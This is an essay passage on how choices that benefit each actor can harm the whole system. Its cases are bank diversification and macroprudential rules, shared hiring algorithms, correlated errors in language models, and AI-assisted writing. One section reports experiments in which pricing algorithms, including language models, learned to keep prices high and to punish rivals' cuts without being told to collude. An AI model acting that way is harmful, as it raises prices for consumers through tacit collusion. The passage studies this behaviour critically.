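Behaviour can be beneficial at one level and harmful at another without either strong or weak emergence. Even if Chalmers is right about consciousness, the gap he describes is between a driver's brain and the driver's annoyance, not between the drivers and the traffic. The Braess network doesn't require weak emergence either, since two lines of arithmetic are enough to show that the shortcut lengthens every journey. Schelling's rows of stars and zeros may well be weakly emergent, because the usual way to find out who ends up next to whom is to make the moves. Weak emergence affects how easily people can foresee a harm, but not whether it occurs.

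Effective information and multiscale variety do not measure benefit or harm, so identifying a reversal with either one also requires a measure of who gains and who loses. Bar-Yam's example of the lights does show why testing single parts, or even pairs, can miss a reversal.

In the simplest reversals, such as the standing crowd, small harms to other people add up. For the total harm to be more than a sum, the parts have to interact, as in the Braess network, or their outcomes have to be correlated. Suppose tying 100 ladders together halves each one's chance of falling, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20, but any fall now brings down all of them. Each ladder is safer, but the chance that all 100 fall at once rises from almost zero to 1 in 20.

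## 2000 to 2011: banks that were safer one by one and riskier together

A bank that spreads its lending over many industries is less likely to fail. But if other banks spread their lending in the same way, all of them become more likely to fail together. Until the financial crisis of 2008, supervisors mostly paid attention to the first effect.

### Supervising one bank at a time

A bank fails when its losses use up its capital, the funding that belongs to its shareholders rather than to depositors or other lenders. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of supervisors from the main industrial countries, agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, with safer assets counting for less. The percentage did not depend on a bank's size or on what other banks held.

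In *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, Crockett (2000) called this kind of supervision microprudential, because it aims to limit the chance that any one bank will fail. A macroprudential approach aims to limit the cost to the economy when a large part of the system gets into trouble. Crockett headed the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, and was speaking to supervisors. He compared the banking system to an investor's portfolio, where a microprudential supervisor watches each share separately and a macroprudential one watches the total.

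He had two objections to the maxim that the system is stable as long as every bank is sound. Keeping every bank sound is too strict a goal, because the occasional failure does little harm, and protecting every bank gives bankers and their lenders less reason to be careful. It can also be insufficient, because what one bank does to stay sound may weaken the others. Lending less in a recession is prudent for a single bank, but if all banks do it, more of their customers go out of business and the banks' existing loans get worse. Crockett admitted that a supervisor would hardly tell a bank to keep lending for that reason.

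Crockett also thought that supervisors and bankers misjudged when risk was high. Near the peak of a boom, asset prices are high and few borrowers default, so the usual indicators show very little risk. He suggested that risk builds up during the boom and only becomes visible in the recession, so banks should add to their reserves in good years. The International Monetary Fund estimated that more than a dozen banking crises in the previous 15 years had each directly cost over 10 per cent of a country's annual output.

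### Limits that make banks sell together

In *Sending the Herd off the Cliff Edge*, the economist Avinash Persaud (2000) worried about how banks measured risk. Many of them had adopted a limit called daily earnings at risk. A bank uses past prices to estimate how much it could lose in a day with a probability of, say, 1 per cent, and keeps that estimate below a ceiling.

Suppose a bank has $1 billion of investments whose daily changes in value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 per cent. The bank has a 1 per cent chance of losing more than about $23 million in a day, and suppose its ceiling for this figure is also $23 million. If prices become twice as volatile, the figure rises to about $47 million, and the bank has to sell half its investments to get back down to the ceiling. One bank can probably sell $500 million without much effect on prices. But if twenty banks have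 similar investments and ceilings, they all try to sell at once, $10 billion in total, and the institutions that would normally buy are selling too. The drop in prices makes them more volatile, so the banks have to sell again.

This is an interaction, because the harm done by one bank's sale depends on how many others are selling. The ceiling is a good rule for a bank whose competitors use a different one. In *Liquidity Black Holes*, Persaud (2002) argued that a market needs diverse participants for people to be able to sell when they want to, and that risk limits like these were spreading from banks to other financial institutions. A pension fund that will not need its money for twenty years can buy during a panic, unless it has to obey a limit on daily losses.

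Something like this happened in August 2007, when several hedge funds that chose shares by computer lost heavily within a few days while the American stock market as a whole barely moved. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo suggested that one large fund had sold its holdings in a hurry, hurting other funds with similar models and leading them to sell too. Their evidence was indirect, because they could not see what the funds owned.

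By then, central bankers knew the argument well. Borio (2003), in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, had developed Crockett's distinction at the BIS. Crockett's successor, Knight (2006), in *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability*, thought the macroprudential view had gained ground but still faced analytical, institutional and political obstacles. Few regulators had acted on it. Spain, the exception, had required its banks to set aside extra reserves in good years. According to *Building on the counter cyclical consensus*, written during the crisis, support for rules that tighten in booms had come mainly from a few academics and international organisations, particularly the United Nations and the BIS.

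Research on contagion had also been reassuring. *Default Cascades* (2012) recounts that earlier studies typically found that one bank's failure would not bring down others, and that the crisis raised doubts about their methods. A test that follows only unpaid loans from one bank to the next will miss the damage done when several banks have to sell the same assets.

### Two banks and two assets

Banks can become more likely to fail together even if none of them affects another. Suppose two assets have independent yearly losses, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A bank fails if it loses more than 2 in a year.

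If each bank holds a different asset, each has a 2.3 per cent chance of failing. The chance that both fail is 0.023 × 0.023, or about 0.05 per cent.

If each bank instead holds half of each asset, a bad year for one asset often coincides with a better year for the other, so the standard deviation of the mixture is only 1/√2, or 0.71. A loss of 2 is now 2.83 standard deviations, and each bank's chance of failing drops to 0.23 per cent. But the banks now own the same assets, so they always fail together, and the chance of a joint failure is also 0.23 per cent. Sharing the assets therefore makes each bank about ten times less likely to fail but makes a joint failure about 4.5 times more likely.

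Two examples show why. If one asset loses 3 and the other breaks even, one specialised bank fails, but two diversified banks would each lose 1.5 and survive. If one asset loses 3.5 and the other loses 1, again only one specialised bank fails, but the diversified banks each lose 2.25 and both fail. Any year that destroys both specialised banks would also destroy both diversified ones, since the average of two losses above 2 is above 2, but the second example shows that both diversified banks can fail in a year when one specialised bank survives.

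Whether diversification helps here depends on how much worse it is for both banks to fail than for one. If a single failure costs 1, the last two columns of the table give the average total cost over 1,000 years when a joint failure costs 2 and 30, respectively.

| What each bank holds | Each bank fails | Both fail | Total cost if a joint failure costs 2 | Total cost if it costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
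| A different asset | 2.3% | 0.05% | 46 | 60 |
| Three quarters of one asset, a quarter of the other | 0.57% | 0.09% | 11 | 37 |
| Half of each | 0.23% | 0.23% | 5 | 70 |

In the middle row, the banks have opposite favourites. Full diversification is best by a wide margin if a joint failure is no worse than two separate ones. It remains better than complete specialisation until a joint failure costs about 24 times as much as a single one. The partial mixture is better than both extremes when a joint failure costs between about 7 and 90 times as much as a single one. A supervisor who looked only at the first column of percentages would always choose the last row.

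Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, proved more generally that if a systemic crisis has costs beyond those of the individual failures, full diversification is no longer best for society, and the best amount may be very small. Tasca et al. (2017) explain Wagner's argument as an externality between banks. When one bank diversifies, the other becomes more likely to have to sell its assets at a loss, for example because no healthy bank is left to buy them. The first bank has no reason to consider this when deciding how much to diversify.

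Nicholas Beale, the ecologist Robert May and their co-authors studied the same conflict in 2011 with more banks and more assets. They assumed that harm to the economy grows faster than the number of failed banks. In their models, the expected harm depended mostly on how much risk the banks took and how different their holdings were. They therefore suggested that regulators encourage "diverse diversification", in which every bank spreads its risks in a different way.

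This is possible in the example if there are four independent assets instead of two, because each bank can then hold half of each of two assets that the other doesn't own. Each bank still has a 0.23 per cent chance of failing each year, as it did when they owned the same mixture, but both now fail in the same year only about once in 180,000 years instead of once in 430. In practice, few large investments stay independent of one another in a severe recession, so banks would get far less than the full benefit.

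The bell curve also makes ordinary diversification look better than it is, because it treats extreme losses as very rare. If one asset loses 5 in a bad year, that is usually enough to ruin both banks if they are diversified, but only one if they are specialised. When such losses are possible, diversifying protects each bank less and makes the two more likely to fail together.

It is hard to tell how much this contributed to the 2008 crisis, because many banks that owned securities backed by the same American mortgages also had very little capital and relied on loans they had to renew every few days or weeks. Data on banks in many countries from 2002 to 2012 do not clearly support the theory. Banks that specialised in fewer industries were less exposed to systemic crises, as Wagner's argument might suggest, but banks whose lending differed more from that of their competitors were more exposed.

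### Banks as an ecosystem

In *Rethinking the financial network* (2009), Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England compared the collapse of the financial system to power cuts, epidemics and damaged ecosystems. He and May developed the comparison in *Nature* in 2011.

May had shown in 1972 that a large ecosystem is not necessarily stable. In his model, S species affect each other at random through a share C of the possible links between them, and σ is the typical strength of a link relative to how quickly each species recovers by itself. The system almost always returns to balance after a small disturbance if σ√(SC) is below 1, and almost never does if it is above 1. With 100 species, a tenth of the possible links and a strength of 0.25, the result is 0.25 × √10, or 0.79, so the system is stable. With 200 species and everything else the same, it is 1.12, so the system is unstable even though no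 link has become stronger.

Haldane and May used simple models of banks to study how one bank's failure can lead to others. The failed bank does not repay what it borrowed from other banks. Its assets are sold off, which lowers the price of similar assets elsewhere. Frightened lenders may also stop lending to banks that have not lost anything yet. Links between banks affect these processes differently. If a bank fails owing $10 billion, each lender loses less when there are more of them to share the loss. But when the price of a widely held asset falls, each holder loses in proportion to what it owns, however many others hold it.

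They recommended that regulators require the largest and best-connected banks to hold more capital, much as a vaccination campaign might start with the people likely to infect the most others. They also favoured dividing the system into modules, so that a failure in one part would be less likely to spread to the rest, just as the insulated walls in Simon's building slowed the spread of heat.

According to Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?*, the physicist Neil Johnson objected that anyone proposing policies should first test such models rigorously against data. He asked whether people would fly in a paper plane enlarged to the size of a 747. The economist Thomas Lux was more favourable. In *Network theory is sorely required* (2011), he did not dispute that this was a toy model, but Scientific American quotes him as calling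 it "essential" to use existing knowledge of networks when studying the risks of banking.

The comparison has other weaknesses. May's result is about random links, and neither food webs nor banks are linked at random. Banks can also see a crisis coming and change what they do, and unlike fish, they may take more risk because they expect the government to rescue them. Haldane and May acknowledged that today's ecosystems have survived a very long process of evolution, whereas modern finance is recent.

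Johnson seems right that regulators could not use the models to work out how much capital to require. But the main recommendation drawn from them didn't depend on ecology. Crockett had already argued in 2000, without ecological comparisons, that supervisors should demand more from banks whose failure would do more damage.

### What the crisis changed

In 2009 G20 leaders endorsed the macroprudential approach, and in 2010 the Basel Committee agreed the Basel III rules. These raised the minimum capital requirement for every bank and added requirements that make sense only for the system as a whole.

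In a later paper, Borio divides the macroprudential task into a time dimension, which is how risk builds up over the years, and a cross-sectional dimension, which is how risk is distributed among institutions. The countercyclical buffer addresses the time dimension. National authorities can require banks to hold extra capital of up to 2.5 per cent of their risk-weighted assets when lending is growing too fast, and can lift the requirement in a slump. To address the cross-sectional dimension, regulators require about 30 of the world's most important banks to hold extra capital of at least 1 per cent. They also began to run regular stress tests, in which they calculate how a group of banks would fare in the same imaginary recession.

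The best evidence for building reserves in good years comes from Spain. Gabriel Jiménez and colleagues compared Spanish banks that the rules affected differently and found that, during the crisis, firms whose banks had built larger reserves were able to borrow more and kept more of their workers. But the reserves were much too small for the collapse in property prices, and in 2012 Spain needed European loans to rescue some of its banks. The countercyclical buffer has been tested less. The Bank of England cut its buffer from 1 per cent to zero in March 2020 to encourage lending during the pandemic, but most countries had nothing to release because they had never raised theirs above zero.

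The surcharges seem to have done little harm to the wider economy. Giovanni Favara and colleagues found that American banks subject to them lent less to companies, but those companies borrowed more from other banks, so total lending hardly changed. This shift may have made the financial system less dependent on the largest banks. Some large banks have also shrunk certain activities at the end of the year, when regulators measure how important they are to the system.

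The record of stress tests is mixed. In 2009 American regulators tested the 19 largest banks and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion, which helped to restore confidence. In July 2011 the Belgian-French bank Dexia passed the European test, and three months later it needed a rescue. The 2022 American test covered a recession in which interest rates fell. Rates rose instead, and in March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank collapsed after heavy losses on its bonds. It had not taken the 2022 test, because transition rules for fast-growing banks delayed its first test until 2024, and it was not subject to the extra capital requirement for global banks. But many other banks had similar losses, and the government guaranteed all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits for fear of a wider panic.

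Banks have more capital than they did in 2008, which makes them safer both individually and together. However, neither the buffer nor the surcharge requires banks to differ from one another, and a stress test may make them more alike by encouraging them all to prepare for the same recession. World Commerce Review's *The paradox of perfect supervision* argues that most banks now use standard Basel III models and therefore find the same risks in the same assets, so they will still try to sell the same things in a crisis. A column on the economics website VoxEU went further and claimed that regulation had made a systemic crisis more likely than ever, because it controls the risks that banks can measure and neglects those that arise inside the system. This claim is difficult to test because, although most banks survived the shocks of 2020 and 2023, central banks helped a great deal both times.

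### AI models and herding

Persaud's concern has returned now that financial firms use AI. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20, warned that if many firms rely on the same models and data, their trading and lending may become more correlated. It also worried that they would depend on a small number of suppliers. The Bank of England made similar points in April 2025. A weakness in a widely used model could lead many banks to misjudge the same risk, and trading models could take similar positions and then sell together in a crisis. (Language models from different companies also tend to make some of the same mistakes, so buying from different suppliers might not be enough.)

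These are warnings, and nobody has shown that AI has already caused a crisis of this kind. In a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in late 2024, 75 per cent of British financial firms said they used AI, but only 2 per cent of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI and lacked good data. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee of the House of Commons criticised British regulators for waiting to see what would happen, and called for AI-specific stress tests.

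One experiment suggests that AI traders might herd less than people do. In 2025 Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve, had language models play a trading game that other researchers had given to human professionals. Each player received private information about an asset and could see what earlier players had done. The models relied more on their own information than people had and were less inclined to herd, although they did herd in some versions when told to maximise profit.

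But each trader in that game had different information. Banks that buy the same model and feed it the same market data could sell on the same day without copying one another.

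## 2020 to 2026: what changes when everyone adopts the same kind of algorithm

Employers increasingly share models too. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of American employers screen or rank job applicants with algorithms, and that many buy them from the same few suppliers. When many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar systems, this is called algorithmic monoculture. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field contains the same variety. In hiring, though, a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing goes wrong with it.

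### Two firms and one ranking

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagined two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates itself or buy a ranking from a supplier that sells everyone the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. In the Mallows model, a standard description of ranking errors, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. Let the factor be 2 when a firm uses its own judgement. The correct order is twice as likely as an order with one pair reversed, and eight times as likely as the reverse order. The firm puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time. The algorithm is slightly more accurate, with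 a factor of 2.2, and puts the best candidate first 60 per cent of the time.

If both firms use their own judgement, the first to hire gets a candidate worth 1.43 on average and the second gets one worth 1.05. If both use the algorithm, the first gets a candidate worth 1.48 on average, but the second has to take the next name on the same list, who is worth only 1.00 on average. Each firm is equally likely to go first, so its expected result is the average of the two values.

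| Average value of your hire | Rival uses its own judgement | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| You use your own judgement | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| You use the algorithm | 1.282 | 1.239 |

Each firm makes a better hire by switching to the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But once both have switched, each firm's hire is worth 1.239, down from 1.241 before either switched. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every journey longer. The second firm to switch gains 0.012 but lowers the value of its rival's hire by 0.043. The combined value of the two hires is highest when exactly one firm uses the algorithm.

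The second firm does worse with a shared list because first place on a separate list is better evidence of quality than second place on the list the first firm has already used. If the supplier's list has the worst candidate on top, the first firm hires that person, and the second firm must choose from the same faulty list. A list of its own would give it another chance to find the best candidate.

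The shared list lowers the average quality of the firms' hires because they compete for the same people, so the list's value to one firm depends on whether the other is using it. The list also makes the firms' errors correlated, but correlation alone would not cause this harm. If the firms recruited from separate pools, both would get the better first choice, worth 1.48 instead of 1.43.

### How much monoculture costs

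Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, in the Mallows model, some level of accuracy always produces this result, whatever the candidates are worth. In the example, though, it happens only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3 and 60.5 per cent of the time. Below that range, the second firm does better to keep its own judgement, and above it, both firms gain by sharing the algorithm. With a factor of 3, for instance, each firm's average hire is worth 1.308.

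The losses in their other examples are also small. In one case where errors follow a bell curve, monoculture reduced the total value by about 4 per cent. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's result fell from about 0.552 to 0.551. Under the Plackett-Luce model, another standard model of ranking errors, sharing a list has no effect, because once the top candidate has gone, the rest of the list is as good as a new one.

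Robert Kleinberg (not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper), Sinanaj and Tardos proved a more general limit in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026). With any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private advice, the people hired in equilibrium are worth at least half as much as those hired under the best possible choice of advice. The proof divides the people hired under the best arrangement into two groups. In equilibrium, some of them have already gone to a firm that hired earlier, so their value is not lost. The rest are still available when their firm's turn comes, so that firm could get at least their value, on average, by switching to the advice it would use in the best arrangement. No firm gains by switching in equilibrium, so the firms must already be getting at least that much. The bound follows because one of the two groups accounts for at least half the value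 of the best arrangement.

The proof assumes that no candidate has negative value, and that each source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Without the second condition, the loss has no limit. The first matters too, because a bad employee can cost a firm more than they bring in. Kleinberg and Raghavan constructed cases in which monoculture turned a positive total into a negative one.

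Firms may also avoid some of the loss by changing how they use a shared list. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, a 2025 paper by Jackie Baek and colleagues, considers firms that all choose whom to interview at the same time. If they simply follow the list, they waste interviews on the same few people. The paper reports that total results can improve drastically when firms take their rivals' choices into account.

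The supplier could also pool what the firms know. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, simulated markets of 1,000 candidates in which each firm's estimate of a candidate contained an independent error. An "ensemble" that averaged the firms' estimates and gave every firm the result produced the best hires. Separate estimates did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse than both. If each estimate has a typical error of 0.5, the average of 25 independent estimates has a typical error of 0.1. Hedden and Raghavan admit that such an ensemble might be impractical, since someone would have to pay to collect all the separate information.

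### Who gets a job

Applicants may fare differently from firms. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg found in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) that when all firms use the same ranking, everyone who gets a job gets it at their favourite firm. An applicant who is good enough for one firm is good enough for all of them and can choose. When firms use different rankings, an applicant may get an offer only from their tenth choice.

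In reply to the usual fear that an applicant rejected by a shared algorithm will not get a job anywhere, Hedden and Raghavan argue that if there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be without a job whether firms use the same algorithm or different ones. Using different algorithms changes who those ten are, but not how many there are. It also doesn't guarantee that people take turns being left out. Suppose two firms are each hiring one person, and one ranks three candidates A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A. They hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms hire C and A, and B is left out again. If the firms had shared a single ranking and it reversed, a different person would be left out the second year.

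If the number of jobs is fixed, this is a good answer to the claim that monoculture must increase unemployment. It is less reassuring for someone who keeps getting the same low score. Hedden and Raghavan think a decent algorithm would take account of new qualifications and recent work, but whether real algorithms do so quickly enough is an empirical question.

They think a stronger objection is that an algorithm that always recommends the person with the best record may never discover that someone with an unlucky start is better. They simulated 1,000 people who each chose between two options with unknown success rates, always picking the one with the better record so far. People were more likely to end up wrong about which option was better when everyone saw the same record than when they were divided into groups that kept separate records. The harm comes from interaction, because early choices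 determine what later people can learn.

### Rejected by every system

In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to measure whether systems fail the same people. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if two employers each reject half of the same applicants, and their decisions are independent, 25 per cent of applicants should be rejected by both. If 40 per cent are rejected by both, the ratio is 1.6. In their experiments, training systems on the same data increased this overlap, but building them on the same large pre-trained model had mixed effects.

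*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), by Connor Toups and colleagues, examined nine commercial systems that recognised emotions in faces, identified spoken commands or judged the tone of a text. The share of cases that every system for a given task got wrong was often about half the error rate of the most accurate one. If three systems each had a 10 per cent error rate, this pattern would mean that all three failed on about 5 per cent of cases, compared with only 0.1 per cent if their errors were independent. Some of the overlap must arise because certain cases, such as muffled recordings, are hard for any system.

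The 2026 study by Bommasani and colleagues is closer to what job applicants experience. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from pymetrics, a company whose algorithms assess people by how they play online games. On average, the algorithms rejected 41.8 per cent of applications, meaning that they "did not recommend" them, and usually no human then considered them. If each decision were independent and had this chance of rejection, about 3 per cent of people who applied for four positions would be rejected for all four, but the actual figure was 10 per cent. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were rejected for all ten, compared with about 0.02 per cent on the same rough calculation.

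One reason is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so a bad result from one afternoon could count in every application the person made during that time. The company also sometimes used one model for several employers, so a second application to a different firm could get the same score.

People who keep applying may be weaker candidates than those who find a job quickly. To account for this, Bommasani and colleagues took a random sample of applicants and calculated how 495 of the company's models would have scored them. Every applicant passed at least 11 per cent of the models, but people apply for only some positions. When the researchers sampled only from positions connected to those a person had applied for, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

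It is harder to know how much of this the supplier caused. The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment, in which other economists had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment followed the pattern expected from independent decisions. However, the economists had designed the applications to be about equally attractive. Real applicants differ in ability, so even recruiters who never share an algorithm would tend to reject some of the same people. Rejections of the real applicants coincided more often than independent decisions would produce, but this excess probably overstates the effect of monoculture.

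The harm here comes from correlation between the employers' decisions. One employer's rejection does not change how another's algorithm works, but a person rejected by all ten employers has no income from any of them. As with the ladders, testing each algorithm separately would not reveal this harm.

In the same data, the average across positions hides harm in some of them. Across all positions, the algorithms recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white ones. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the American "four-fifths" guideline, under which a ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation. But about one in ten positions, taken separately, fell below the guideline for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. Those positions received 26 per cent of Black applicants' applications.

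### Language models that make the same mistakes

Buying from different suppliers would be a simple remedy if their systems made different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do. They took multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly and counted how often the models had chosen the same wrong answer.

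| Set of models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 models on the Helm leaderboard | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company were more alike, but so were more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. This similarity also makes it risky to use one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues had a model mark other models' answers, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted mistakes that it also made.

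Random guessing is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and models that get it wrong choose them 70, 15 and 15 per cent of the time. If two models both get it wrong independently, they will still agree about 54 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²). *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates how often other models agree on each question and compares each pair of models with that figure.

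Another check is to allow for each model's own habits, such as favouring option A. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) did this for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude on 46 difficult science questions. The models still seemed to share some errors and gave those answers with high confidence, but the sample was small and one comparison was not statistically significant. Some shared errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On one of these, all 37 chose the same answer, so the answer key for that question is worth checking.

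The evidence for some shared error is strong, but the agreement rates of 60 and 42 per cent do not measure a common flaw. They are also weak evidence about open-ended work, where there is no fixed list of wrong answers to choose from.

Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring with real CVs. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen language model to select the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, though some of them may have been unsuitable. If the firms had chosen independently at random, only 0.3 per cent would have got none. The researchers also ran a version in which each firm had one vacancy and applicants could choose among offers, and the results were much as Peng and Garg had predicted. Firms made the worst hires when they all used the same model, but successful applicants got jobs they liked better. Sharing a model also reduced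 the advantage of people with time to apply widely. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

Firms in this simulation did best when they used the newest models from several companies. These models' mistakes were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy more than made up for this.

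A market can also undo some of the uniformity. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which language models chose carriers. The models' choices were extremely similar on the first day, but whether they stayed similar depended on how prices, capacities and ratings responded.

### Pricing software at petrol stations

The clearest evidence of interaction in a real market comes from software that sets prices, which became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how the stations' margins changed, meaning the difference between the price of fuel and what it costs the station. They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how a station set its prices.

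A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy the software at a time when its margins were about to change anyway. The researchers therefore relied on adoption decisions by the brand's headquarters, which should depend less on conditions at any one station. An earlier working paper by Assad and colleagues gives these estimates:

| Local market | Effect on margins |
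|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No increase |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | Up 28% |

Margins rose only when both of two competing stations adopted the software, so the effect of one station's software depended on what the other station used. If the software simply helped a station judge what its customers would pay, a station without competitors should have gained as well. If each adopter raised its margin regardless of its rival, margins should have risen somewhat when only one of the two stations adopted.

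Faster reactions are one possible explanation. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents, earning €100 each. If one cuts its margin to 8 cents, it takes all the customers and earns €160 a day until the other matches the cut. After that, both earn €80 a day. If matching takes a full day, the station that cut its price gains €60 before it starts to lose €20 a day. If matching takes an hour, it gains only €2.50, which it loses over the next three hours. So when both stations react quickly, neither has a reason to cut its price. If only one can react quickly, it can still profit by undercutting the slower one.

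Higher margins benefit the stations, but drivers pay for them, so the harm appears only when the measure includes customers. Most of the drivers' loss is a transfer to the stations. The loss to everyone together is smaller and comes mainly from fuel that people would have bought at the lower price but did not.

The study does not show that anyone agreed to fix prices, and Clark and Ershov, two of its authors, say only that adoption "may have softened competition". It also can't show how the software worked. Rivals who buy from the same supplier might end up coordinating through it, which would be a different problem from two programs separately learning not to undercut each other.

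### Do pricing algorithms learn to collude?

In a 2020 experiment, Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. Nobody told the algorithms to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices. They usually learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, as cartel members do to punish one who cheats, and then both gradually returned to the high price.

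The main objection is that the algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. A real firm could not afford to charge so many bad prices, and its costs and competitors would change long before the algorithm had finished learning. Firms could train their software in a simulation first, but it would then have to respond to rivals that were not in the simulation. The result also depends on how the algorithm is designed. John Asker and colleagues found that prices came much closer to the competitive level when the algorithms also calculated what they would have earned at prices they had not charged, and learned from those results.

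Language models weaken the objection about time, since they have already learned a great deal before they set their first price. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had models set prices in a similar simulated market and found that they soon charged more than the competitive price. The instructions did not mention collusion, but small changes to them greatly affected how high prices went. However, a simulated market with two sellers and steady demand is much simpler than most real markets, where new firms may enter, customers may shop around, and a manager may overrule the software.

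The high prices in these experiments come from the interaction between the algorithms, since each one's best price depends on how its rival will respond. Using different algorithms might make those responses harder to learn, but it would not remove the incentive to keep prices high. A regulator who tested one seller's software against a rival with a fixed price might find nothing wrong, because that rival would never retaliate against a price cut.

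## 2023 to 2026: better individual work and less variety overall

People use the same AI tools to write, design, do research, hire and set prices. These tools can improve each person's work while making everyone's work more alike. The first clear demonstration of this was an experiment with short stories, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024).

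### Stories with a shared source of ideas

Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned each person to write unaided, with the option of asking OpenAI's GPT-4 for one story idea, or with the option of asking for up to five. Each idea was three sentences long, and writers could not copy and paste it. Most of the writers who could ask for ideas (88 per cent) did so.

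Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. They scored each story on novelty and on usefulness, defined as suitability for young readers and potential as a published book. Doshi and Hauser measured similarity using embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They compared each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories written under the same conditions.

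| Compared with unaided stories | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the other stories | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

The increase in similarity was about a tenth of the range of the unaided stories' scores, which spanned only 8.1 points on a scale that runs to 100.

Less creative writers gained the most. Before the experiment, everyone took a standard creativity test that asked them to name ten words as different from one another as possible. Among people who did badly on it, access to five ideas raised novelty by 10.7 per cent and usefulness by 11.5 per cent, while the most creative writers hardly gained at all.

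Stories can be rated more novel even as they become more alike. One likely reason is that each rater read only six stories, two on each topic, so a plot that many writers had used could still seem new.

Doshi and Hauser compare their result to a social dilemma, because writers who get better ratings with AI have a reason to keep using it even if stories overall become less varied. However, no writer in the experiment lost anything, unlike most spectators in the standing crowd. The benefit is a better rating and the harm is less variety, so the effect reverses between levels only if someone values variety, such as a publisher or a person who reads a lot of stories.

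Writers in the experiment also could not discuss their stories with the AI, and nobody paid them to be original. Later studies changed both conditions.

### How variety depends on the number of users

Doshi and Hauser compared groups in which either everyone or no one had access to AI, but in practice some people use a tool and others don't. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) provides a formula for such mixed groups. It defines collective diversity as the average difference between two works drawn at random from everything a population produces, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

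Suppose a share x of people use the tool. The chance that both works come from people without it is (1 − x)², the chance that both come from users is x², and the chance of one of each is 2x(1 − x). If H is the diversity of the unaided works, A is the diversity of the assisted works, and B is the average difference between an unaided work and an assisted one, then

collective diversity = (1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)B

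Average quality rises in a straight line with the number of users, from the unaided level to the assisted level, because each new user adds the same amount.

Suppose, as an invented example, that H is 0.60, A is 0.30, B is 0.65, and the tool raises the quality of a person's work from 0.50 to 0.60.

| Share of people using the tool | Average quality | Collective diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.500 | 0.600 |
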